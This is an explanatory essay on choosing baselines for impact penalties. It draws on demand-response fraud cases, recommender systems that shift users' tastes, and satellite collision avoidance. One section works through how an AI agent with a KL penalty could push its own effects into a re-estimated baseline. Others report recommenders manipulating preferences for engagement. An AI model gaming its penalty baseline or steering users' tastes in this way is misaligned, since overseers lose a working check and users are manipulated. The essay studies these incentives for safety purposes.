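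An earlier FERC order, of July 2012, sets out the staff's allegation that the mill then repeatedly offered reductions at the lowest permitted price to freeze the inflated baseline. This can work in any programme that leaves event days out of the average, because if the operator keeps accepting a customer's offers, there are no new ordinary days to include.

The mill agreed to a $10 million penalty and to return about $2.8 million in profits, without admitting or denying the allegations. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted about $3 million in total. The consultancy that had advised the mill denied wrongdoing. It said the programme had a design flaw and was later ended.

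The second case concerns the industrial gas company Linde, which took part in a demand-response programme between August 2017 and July 2022. The programme paid Linde's plant for the difference between its baseline and its actual use. In January 2024, FERC approved an agreement that required Linde and an Indiana utility to pay a combined $66.7 million for manipulating the programme.

### Control groups, declarations and tests

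One remedy is to compare customers with a control group outside the programme. A household cannot raise its baseline by wasting electricity if the baseline comes from other people's meters. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) refines this idea. A synthetic control is generally a weighted mix of other customers, chosen to match the customer's past electricity use.

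But a paper mill may have no close match, and people who volunteer for a programme may differ from those who don't. A simple control group also gives only the participants' average reduction. If the company pays each household for that average, a household that does nothing earns as much as one that switches off its air conditioner.

Another remedy is to let customers declare their own baselines, as in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019). Ellman and Xiao explain that in such programmes the company leaves some customers out of each event and penalizes those customers if their use differs from what they declared.

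A large penalty is not enough, because a customer who has declared too much can run extra appliances to match the declaration when left out. At the prices in the earlier example, each kWh of exaggeration earns the customer $0.50 when the company calls on them and wastes $0.15 when it does not. Exaggeration therefore pays unless the company leaves the customer out of more than about three quarters of events. Preventing it is expensive, since the company must enrol many customers it will not call on at any given event. The penalty also falls on honest households that are bad at predicting their own use.

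Operators can also test customers. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, requires sellers of reductions to show each year that they can deliver them, either in a test or by having followed the operator's instructions the year before. In November 2025, FERC accepted stricter rules for some of these tests and for exemptions from them. A test can expose a customer that has nothing to switch off, but it can't show what a customer would have used on another day, so a factory could pass the test in spring and then sell a planned summer shutdown as a reduction. Random checks on ordinary days would make it riskier to inflate a baseline, but the company would still have to distinguish deliberate waste from extra use caused by a hot afternoon or a new electric car.

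### What this means for an agent with a baseline

The score in these programmes is the baseline minus actual use, so raising the baseline by one unit earns as much as saving one unit. A controller that maximizes the score will do whichever is easier. It can raise the baseline without any concept of cheating, and the Honolulu battery controller had none.

The same applies to an AI agent with a KL penalty if its designers keep re-estimating the passive dynamics from recent records. Suppose an event normally happens on 1% of steps, so the penalty for forcing it is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the agent first makes the event happen on 10% of steps, the penalty is 0.14 nats per step, or 1.4 nats over a window of ten steps. Ignoring sampling noise, the new baseline for the event is 10%, and the penalty for forcing it falls to 2.3 nats. The agent therefore saves 2.3 nats the first time it forces the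 event, which more than offsets the earlier 1.4. This gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to put its own effects into its baseline, whereas in the biased coin example they entered by accident.

Using records from before the agent was deployed prevents this, but those records become outdated as people buy electric cars, batteries and solar panels. Setting the baseline during a trial period is no safer if the agent can tell that the trial will be used for this, as the mill in Rumford could. The best source is current data that the agent cannot affect, such as electricity use in comparable households outside the programme, as long as there are enough of them.

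## Recommended content: how tastes would have changed anyway

A recommender system, the program that picks the posts, videos or products each user sees, can't measure people's tastes directly, so it has to infer them from clicks. It also affects those tastes, since people rarely come to like things they never come across. But tastes also change without recommenders, as when people make new friends, have children or get tired of a subject. A recommender penalized for every change in its users' tastes would have a reason to keep those tastes fixed, much as the gridworld agent with a starting-state baseline kept the sushi from the hungry human.

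*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalizing a recommender only for departures from "natural preference shifts", the changes that would have happened without it. Its main concern is systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. Such a system can increase engagement by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, for example because the platform has more content of that kind.

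### A random feed in place of an all-seeing user

Carroll and colleagues start from an ideal case in which a user can reach all content directly and has the capacity to take it in. This user's tastes would develop without anyone else selecting what they see. No such user exists, so nobody can collect data on one. Instead, they use a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the recommender's choices, but the user still sees only a small part of what is available.

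In their model, a user's preferences at step t are a list of numbers u_t, and an item is a list x_t of the same length. The user's engagement with the item is x_tᵀu_t, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The distance between the preferences that develop under a recommender π and those that develop under the random one is

D = Σ E[ x_tᵀ u_t^π − x_tᵀ u_t^rnd ]

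The sum runs over all steps, and x_t is always the item the user picked under π. D is therefore the engagement that would disappear if the items stayed the same but the user's tastes had developed naturally.

Suppose a user's weights for cooking and politics are 0.2 and 0.9 under the recommender, but would have been 0.6 and 0.4 with a random feed. A political video is worth 0.9 to the actual user but would have been worth 0.4 with the random feed, so it adds 0.5 to D. A cooking video adds 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. Four political videos and five cooking videos therefore bring D to zero, even though the user's tastes have changed substantially. A KL divergence between the two ways the tastes could develop would be zero only if the two matched. But D has the advantage of being measured in engagement, so a designer can weigh it directly against what the platform earns.

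The team also uses a cruder baseline, the user's initial preferences u_0. Subtracting a third of each distance from the engagement leaves equal shares of three terms:

⅓ [ x_tᵀ u_t^π + x_tᵀ u_0 + x_tᵀ u_t^rnd ]

A recommender trained on this objective has to choose content that suits a user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

### Learning how tastes change from clicks

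Computing D for a new recommender requires forecasting how people's tastes would change under it and how they would change under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues learn to make both forecasts from a platform's existing records of what each user saw and picked.

A neural network takes a user's history and gives probabilities for the user's next preferences. A choice model then turns these into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. The chance of picking an item is proportional to the item's share of the list times exp(β × engagement). Users pick an item with one more unit of engagement 2.7 times as often when β is 1, and 55 times as often when β is 4. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match what users picked, so the network can learn about preferences nobody has observed.

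To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the team has it produce a list, samples the user's pick from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. Running the same loop with random lists gives the natural shifts in taste. The method relies on a choice model specified beforehand, because a click alone doesn't show whether the user liked the item or just found nothing better.

### What the penalty did in simulation

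The team tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Their choices are most predictable near 80 degrees, where β is 1, and near 270 degrees, where it is 4. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it can increase engagement by moving users towards those directions. The users also drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. The team trained its models on 7,500 trajectories (interaction histories) of length 10 and checked them on another 2,500.

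The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, with exact information about how those users' preferences change. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next pick, while one trained by reinforcement learning plans ahead. The figures are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 trajectories, and the last column is D.

| Recommender | Engagement, current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural-shift preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
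|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement by driving users' tastes to a single spot. Its content would have had negative value to the people those users would have become with a random feed. The penalty almost closed this gap, but it reduced engagement by 30%, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

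The penalized system's content suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). It was partly serving users' old tastes, as one would expect from a starting-state baseline. Because the penalty combined both baselines, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the natural-shifts baseline.

A company would have to use the learned model instead of exact knowledge. Training worked almost as well that way. With the penalty, recommenders trained only on the learned model scored 5.48 on true engagement and 4.43 on natural-shift preferences. Without it, they scored 6.40 and −1.83. Using the learned model hurt measurement more than training. For the unpenalized system in the table, it estimated a distance of 3.53 when the true one was 8.58. It still ranked the penalized system as better, so it would have helped a company choose between the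 two. But a company that approved any system with an estimated distance below 5 would have approved the manipulative one.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

The comparison with 8.58 is possible only because the team wrote the users' preferences into the simulator. With real people, researchers can check a model's predictions of clicks but not its estimates of preferences. The simulation is somewhat reassuring, because a wrong choice model also predicted clicks less well. The simulation also showed that a model can forecast the average effect of a random feed fairly accurately without any records from such a feed.

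The simulation can't show whether real recommenders manipulate people, because Carroll and colleagues designed it so that a recommender benefits from manipulation. They expect real tastes to depend on much more than the feed, such as beliefs about the world, and think that learning these influences might take far more, and more varied, data. They also define a preference as whatever explains the next click, so someone who keeps clicking on gambling videos counts as preferring them, even if they wish the videos would disappear.

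### Removing the reason to change people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a similar baseline to ensure that a recommender gets no reward for changing people's tastes, rather than to penalize it for doing so.

They call something like a person's tastes a "delicate state", meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. During training, the designers calculate each action's reward as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after a default action. A recommender is then rewarded for meeting tastes but not for changing them.

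In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which gives a reward of 10, while the long path gives 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it can respond to drift without having a reason to cause it.

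They suggest that designers set the default by simulating a trusted policy, writing down a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freezing that state at its present value. They tried all three on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, using a uniformly random recommender as the trusted policy. Each slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, and the random recommender worked slightly better than the other two.

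None of them stopped the drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people what they already like, which strengthens those tastes even if the recommender has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but that stability is hard to prove.

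### A random feed is also an intervention

Even the random recommender in that test changed its users' tastes somewhat. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the random feed also moved users, towards the opposite region from the one the trained recommenders favoured. A random feed is therefore a choice by the modeller, like the random walks in Todorov's grid worlds. If a platform switched off its recommender, people would use search, follow links from friends or read the newest posts from accounts they follow, rather than see random items.

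A "random" feed can also mean more than one thing. Suppose football makes up 60% of a platform's videos but is only one of its ten topics. A feed that picks videos at random is 60% football, while a feed that picks topics at random is 10% football. Suppose also that each day a user's interest in football moves 1% of the way towards football's share of the feed. After 100 days, a user who began at 20% will be at 45% with the first feed and 14% with the second. If a recommender leaves the user at 30%, whether it has suppressed or encouraged their interest in football depends on which feed counts as natural.

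Past recommendations affect this baseline as well. People who make videos tend to make what the recommender rewards, so a random draw from today's catalogue reflects years of its recommendations. Users' initial preferences date from the start of the data, when they had already been using a recommender, and the model learns how tastes change using data from people who have used one throughout. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders will help the model generalize. This variety helps it predict the effect of a new feed, but the records include no examples of people who grew up without a recommender.

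### Which version of a person should judge

Even a perfect forecast of natural shifts in preferences would not settle which changes are welcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with an AI system and how they would have developed if the system had taken only no-ops. They then compare eight objectives for an AI system whose user's preferences can change.

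In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. After three theories his ratings total +100, so a system that maximizes his satisfaction as he rates it at each moment has an incentive to convert him. Judging the system by Bob's natural preferences, the ones he would have had without its influence, removes this incentive.

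That objective fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The example's main character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. A system that serves his natural preferences would push him into poetry, and he would then dislike his life at every later step. So the natural baseline can reward a system for changing someone. It also does not reward a system for improving on what would have happened anyway, which is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

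A stricter rule would require preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. The paper also proposes allowing influence if every version of the person does at least as well, by that version's own preferences, as without the system. For Bob, only doing nothing passes this test too, because one version of him wants conspiracy theories and the other does not. Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems wrong or rules out too much, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that a neat solution exists.

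### Switching off feeds and accounts in 2020

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare real people. If researchers randomly choose who loses a feed, both groups live through the same news and seasons. The comparison therefore accounts for changes in taste over time without researchers having to model them.

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one in which some users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

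In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stop using the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and gave a random 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five further weeks away. Those extra weeks reduced political participation, mainly online, and had close to zero effect on polarization.

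The participants in these experiments had already used the platforms, many for years. The experiments show how people change in the weeks after an influence stops. This matches a world without the influence only if its effects wear off in that time, so the results don't show that people's politics would have been the same without the platforms.

### X's feed, switched on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching users from X's algorithmic feed to its chronological one, and the reverse. In 2023, X let its users choose between the two. The team randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed.

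Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all such questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change.

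If switching the algorithm off reversed this, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 among people who had used the algorithmic feed. It rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this group was three times as large.

The accounts people follow may explain this. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a user follows. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts on the chronological feed would be 9 percentage points higher for the newly exposed users than for users who had never switched. This comparison is based on a few hundred people who installed a browser extension. But the effect of followed accounts would also explain why the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds found so little, since its participants kept the accounts they had come to follow.

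So switching off an algorithmic feed probably doesn't restore the earlier state, at least within seven weeks. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because nobody in it had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two groups had also chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older and more educated, and although the asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and follow them for longer. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* adds that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results could be different today.

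Because of this persistence, a recommender with a control cost would have the same loophole as an agent that launches another program. It would be penalized once for getting a user to follow an activist, but not for the activist's later posts. Only an inaction baseline that begins before the user's first recommendation would count those posts, and no experiment on existing users can provide that baseline.

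### Control groups that still have a recommender

Many experiments keep a recommender in every group. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment in which the control group keeps the recommender from before the test, while most members get a version that Netflix continuously updates. The difference between the groups is the effect of the updates. It is little evidence of what members would watch without recommendations, which account for 80% of viewing hours.

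*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise used the platforms' ordinary ranking as its baseline. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave 9,386 participants on Facebook, X and Reddit either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in participants' warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

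This is a sound way to choose between rankings, and the baseline stays current because the control group always has the platform's latest version. But if the ordinary ranking has already made people more hostile, the baseline includes that hostility.

### When one person leaves and everyone else stays

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if the platforms adopted them, because users would also meet friends who had seen the new feed, and those who write posts would have a reason to write for it. In a similar warning about their own results, Allcott and colleagues say that removing many users, or a whole platform, could change how people get information and what news organizations cover. An experiment that removes one user at a time leaves these unchanged.

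*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers offered more than 1,000 American college students real money to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under different assumptions about what others on campus would do. The table shows the average payment current users required. A negative figure means they would pay for that outcome.

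| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | −$24 | −$6 |

Four weeks without TikTok are thus a loss of $55 if other students stay on it and a gain of $24 if they leave too. The most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished would go away was fear of missing out. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more to have them switched off, so the platforms also affect people who have no account. The figures apply to students on their own campuses and measure what access is worth to them, not how it changes their tastes. Still, they show that the effect of one person leaving can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the platform. With many AI agents, the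 baseline could similarly be one in which a single agent stops while the others continue, or one in which none of them act.

Carroll and colleagues' estimates of natural shifts have the same limitation, because their model treats each user separately. It can estimate how one person's tastes would change with a random feed, but that person's friends would still be talking about what the recommender had shown them.

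Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, because it is hard to observe the same country both with and without a recommendation algorithm. They fitted a model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part determines which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and the other which of those posts the user shares. In the simulation, they then replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed for a growing share of users. With everyone on the chronological feed, users spread their attention over more sources and the audiences of different camps overlapped more, in every month of the data. Sharing fell modestly. Experiments that measure individual attitudes, like the one on Facebook and Instagram, are not designed to detect such changes in the debate as a whole.

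The model reproduces changes in the real debate fairly well, with correlations of 0.86 for the amount of sharing, 0.85 for the spread of attention and 0.61 for the separation of audiences. It assumes that each month resembles the one before, and in March 2020, when Covid-19 reached Italy, it did worse than repeating the previous month's data. It also assumes that politicians and news outlets would have posted the same things as they did under the old feed, although they would probably have posted differently if the algorithm had no longer affected who saw their posts.

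## Satellites in low orbit: when the uncontrolled world is dangerous

A satellite's path without control is much easier to predict than how a person's tastes would have changed. When its thrusters are off, gravity keeps it circling the Earth about every 90 minutes, while drag from the thin air gradually lowers its orbit. Engineers can calculate this path from physics and check it by radar a few hours later. But thousands of other satellites now steer themselves through the same region, so engineers can no longer predict what will happen to a satellite from its path alone.

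### How a collision warning works

A collision warning starts with tracking stations measuring where two objects are and software predicting their paths, with a margin of uncertainty. The operator then calculates the chance of a collision from the predicted miss distance, the angle at which the paths cross and the size of the uncertainties. In 2019, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), US tracking data showed about a week ahead that its Aeolus satellite might pass close to Starlink44, a satellite in SpaceX's internet network. ESA's experts kept recalculating the risk and eventually moved Aeolus.

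Most operators move a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX uses a much lower threshold of 3 in 10 million. Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky* reports that every ten minutes, each SpaceX satellite recalculates its position, predicts its path for the next 48 hours and compares this path with a US military database of other objects. If the risk exceeds the threshold, the satellite fires its thrusters without human approval.

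Like the inaction rollouts from the gridworlds, this forecast starts from the present state and looks a limited time ahead. Its main physical source of error is drag, which changes with solar activity. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, says this makes the predicted probabilities highly inaccurate and that satellites are often "dodging ghosts".

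### When the other satellite moves

A forecast can be out of date within minutes if the other satellite manoeuvres. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which introduces the company's tracking system, gives an example from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass another company's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 metres, with a forecast collision probability of zero. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, which its operator had not told others it planned to do, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the system detecting the change.

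However, inconsistent radar tracking causes more failures than other satellites' manoeuvres do. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) lists 22 cases between December 2025 and May 2026 in which a satellite did not reduce a risk as intended. The company attributes 19 of them to late or inaccurate predictions of the other object's path. Of those 19, twelve came from inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that cannot steer. Five involved newly launched satellites that nobody had properly screened yet, and two involved satellites known to be manoeuvring. So even where the passive dynamics are simple physics, poor measurements of the present state can make the baseline inaccurate.

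Operators can reduce the problem by publishing their planned paths. SpaceX also has agreements with operators whose satellites cross its orbits. Under these agreements, the other operator is responsible for moving its satellite well before the pass, and the Starlink satellite can still move later if the risk remains. Outside these agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the half-year.

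### Counting the manoeuvres

SpaceX reports its manoeuvres every six months. The first two figures below appear in Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), the third in Altagrove's *SpaceX*, and the last in SpaceX's own filing.

| Period | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| June–November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024–May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June–November 2025 | 148,696 |
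| December 2025–May 2026 | 207,152 |

News reports give two different annual totals, and both are right. "About 300,000 in 2025" is the sum of the second and third rows (293,100), and "over 355,000" is the sum of the third and fourth (355,848). Both totals include the half-year in the third row, so adding them together would count it twice.

De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold, which makes the counts in the first two rows hard to compare. The near-tripling between them therefore does not mean that orbit became three times as dangerous. The number then rose by 3%, and then by 39%. In the latest half-year, older satellites manoeuvred at a rate of about 36 times a year each and newer ones about 46 times, or roughly once every eight to ten days.

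The number of manoeuvres is also not the number of collisions avoided, although reports sometimes describe it that way. If the risk had been 3 in 10 million on each of the 355,848 occasions, doing nothing would have led to about 0.1 collisions in total. If it had been 1 in 10,000 each time, doing nothing would have led to about 36. The true risks vary from case to case, and the totals don't show how they were distributed.

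### The CRASH Clock

Each of those risks is calculated on the assumption that the other object will follow its expected path. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) ask instead, in *An Orbital House of Cards*, what would happen if every satellite stopped manoeuvring at once. Their CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) is the expected time from that point until two tracked objects come close enough that they might collide.

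The method treats objects in orbit like molecules in a gas. The team divides low Earth orbit into shells one kilometre thick and finds the density of objects in each. An object on an elongated orbit counts towards each shell according to the share of time it spends there. For satellites in one shell, the rate of possible collisions is

rate = ½ n² A v V

Here n is the number of satellites per unit of volume, A is the area around a satellite within which another might hit it, v is the satellites' typical relative speed, and V is the volume of the shell. The factor of ½ prevents the formula from counting each pair twice. If the orbits point in random directions, v is four thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 kilometres per second at an altitude of 550 kilometres.

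Around that altitude, where Starlink is densest, there are about two satellites per 10 million cubic kilometres, so a band 30 kilometres thick holds about 3,600. With A at 300 square metres, the rate is 0.09 possible collisions per day, or one every 11 days. The total for all shells and all objects, including debris and spent rocket stages, is 0.18 per day for June 2025. The Clock is the inverse of this rate, 5.5 days.

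The chance of at least one possible collision within time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ is the Clock value. With a Clock value of 5.5 days, the chance in the first 24 hours is 17%. With the 4 May 2026 value of 2.5 days, it is 33%. The Clock does not give a fixed time until a possible collision, since at a value of 2.5 days there is still a 37% chance that none occurs in the first 2.5 days.

### How far to trust the number

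The result depends heavily on how close two objects must pass to count as a possible collision. Thiele and colleagues use 10 metres for two satellites, 5 metres for a satellite and a piece of debris, and 10 centimetres for two pieces of debris. They chose large distances because some Starlink satellites are about 29 metres long and could be pointing in any direction after losing control. If the first two distances are reduced to 4.8 and 2.4 metres, the value for June 2025 is 23 days instead of 5.5. The same change raises the value for January 2018 from 164 days to 701, so the Clock falls about thirtyfold over the period either way. This supports Aaron Rosengren, an engineer outside the team, who says in Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that the exact number "matters less than the trend".

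Treating orbits as random is also questionable, because operators space their satellites so that they miss each other. Thiele and colleagues therefore ran a simulation starting from the real orbits, which produced a pass within 100 metres every 42 minutes, compared with every 60 minutes in the formula. The two agree reasonably well, but the simulation used only one starting date and left out air drag. The comparison also uses passes within 100 metres, which are much more common than the passes within 10 metres that matter for the Clock. The team accepts that a well-designed constellation would take some time to lose its spacing, which could lengthen the Clock. Objects too small to track would shorten it.

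The published values differ by date and by version of the paper. The first version gave 121 days for 2018 and, as Gizmodo's *New 'CRASH Clock' Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported, 2.8 days for June 2025. The team then revised the method, which changed the values to 164 and 5.5 days. Thiele told The Brighter Side of News, in *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days*, that the revision followed feedback from other researchers. The first version may have counted pairs of satellites twice, though this is only an inference from the figures. Correcting that would explain why the 2025 value nearly doubled, since such pairs dominated then, and why the 2018 value rose by a smaller proportion, since debris played a larger part.

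The later changes reflect the growing number of satellites. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* gives 3.8 days for January 2026, 3.0 for March and 2.5 for May. The like-for-like fall since June 2025 is therefore from 5.5 days to 2.5, not from 2.8 to 2.5.

Satellite operators tend to emphasize conduct over the number of satellites. SpaceX argues in its filing that even a small system can create high risk if its operator is careless or secretive. Darren McKnight, a debris expert at the tracking company LeoLabs, told Scientific American that orbit would have room for many more satellites if everyone behaved like Starlink. This is consistent with the Clock, which is designed to exclude good conduct to show how much depends on it. A low value also doesn't mean that orbit is about to become unusable. Thiele told TechSpot, in *The "Crash Clock" shows how close we are*, that a major collision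 near 550 kilometres would mean more avoidance manoeuvres and downtime, but not the permanent loss of that orbit.

### One satellite stops, or all of them

Scientific American's article on the Clock attributes the 17% daily chance to "the average satellite", but that figure applies to low Earth orbit as a whole. For one satellite in the dense band near 550 kilometres, the same formula gives a rate of n × A × v, or about 0.00005 per day, which is one possible collision in 53 years even if none of its neighbours moves out of the way. By comparison, SpaceX expects its satellites to work for about five years.

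If the neighbouring satellites keep manoeuvring to avoid collisions, the risk from them mostly disappears, and the remaining risk comes from debris and dead satellites. This is the others-continue baseline, in which one agent stops and all the others carry on. Losing control of one satellite looks mild under this baseline, but partly because the other satellites compensate.

In the nobody-acts baseline, every agent stops at once. Any of the 3,600 satellites in the band could then collide with any other, and the expected time to a collision falls from 53 years to 11 days. Sgobba told Pultarova that doubling the number of satellites roughly quadruples the number of pairs that someone has to watch.

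Between these two cases, a fault in shared software could stop a whole fleet from manoeuvring. For June 2025, Thiele and colleagues put the expected time to a possible collision involving a Starlink satellite at about 6 days if nobody manoeuvres, barely longer than the 5.5 days for all objects. Other operators could still move their own satellites, but they could not separate two drifting Starlink satellites. The danger of the uncontrolled world therefore depends heavily on whether "the agent" means one satellite or the program that steers all of them. The same question arises when a company runs thousands of copies of one AI model.

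Single satellites do fail, so operators can learn something about what happens when one loses control and the others continue operating. SpaceX's filing lists four satellites that lost the ability to manoeuvre between March and June 2026. One was stranded at about 460 kilometres, and the company expected it to fall out of orbit in roughly ten months. A comment under dshr's *The Kessler Syndrome* (2026) quotes LeoLabs as saying that another, Starlink-34343, broke into at least tens of pieces, probably because of an internal fault. SpaceX's filing records only a suspected hardware failure for that satellite.

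### Two agents and one coin

Todorov's fair coin shows how the choice of baseline changes the penalty agents incur. Suppose two agents act on the coin, and each can either halt or apply the tilt that was best for a single agent, which multiplies the odds of heads by 0.37. The chance of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if one agent applies the tilt, and to 0.12 if both do. Neither Todorov nor Thiele and colleagues consider this case, but the figures follow from the KL formula.

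Under the others-continue baseline, each agent compares the actual probability, 0.12, with the 0.27 that the other agent would have produced alone. The divergence is 0.067 nats, so their penalties total 0.13 nats. But their joint departure from the fair coin is 0.33 nats. Neither is penalized for the other 0.19 nats, because each agent's baseline already includes the other's tilt and so counts the fall from 0.50 to 0.27 as something that would have happened anyway.

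The gap widens as more agents apply the same tilt.

| Active agents | Chance of heads | Each agent pays (nats) | All agents pay (nats) | Joint departure from a fair coin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.111 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.69 |

With ten agents, the coin almost never lands heads, but any one of them could stop with almost no effect on the outcome. The penalty that should restrain them is therefore close to zero when their joint effect is greatest.

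Penalizing the two agents in turn would give penalties of 0.11 and 0.07 nats. These total 0.18, which falls short of 0.33, just as the penalties did for the single agent that kept resetting its own baseline.

The nobody-acts baseline gives the full 0.33 nats, but someone must divide it between the agents. If each agent is assigned all of it, the total is twice the joint departure. Equal shares are reasonable for two identical agents, but less so when one operator has 10,000 satellites and the other has one. An agent's share could also change because another agent joined, which the first agent may be unable to prevent or even notice.

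The problem is clearer when one satellite acts as a backup for another. If a visiting satellite had not moved out of a Starlink satellite's way, the Starlink satellite would usually have moved later. Under the others-continue baseline, the visitor's manoeuvre therefore makes almost no difference to the chance of a collision. The Starlink satellite stays where it is, so it seems to have no effect either, but the danger would remain if neither satellite could move.

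Small risks can also add up without any single decision looking wrong. Hugh Lewis, a space debris expert at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre still leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. He expects Starlink's lifetime total to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, at which point the remaining risks would add up to one expected collision. The total may be lower, since SpaceX already acts on risks of 3 in 10 million. If each manoeuvre left that much risk, a million would still add up to 0.3 expected collisions.

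### When doing nothing is unsafe

The Clock also shows how far today's safe orbits depart from the nobody-acts baseline. If nobody manoeuvres, the chance of a day without a possible collision is exp(−1/τ), with τ in days. Guaranteeing such a day therefore means a KL divergence of 1/τ nats from that baseline. This was 0.006 nats in January 2018, 0.18 in June 2025 and 0.40 in May 2026, so the same result now requires a departure about 66 times as large as in 2018.

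A penalty on departures from this baseline would thus grow as idling became more dangerous. The penalty would still be small, and any sensible state cost for a collision would outweigh it. A greater danger is a rule that makes an agent do nothing whenever it is unsure. One satellite that follows this rule is probably safe, because its neighbours keep watching for collisions. But a solar storm makes every satellite's position uncertain, so thousands of satellites with the same rule could all stop manoeuvring at once.

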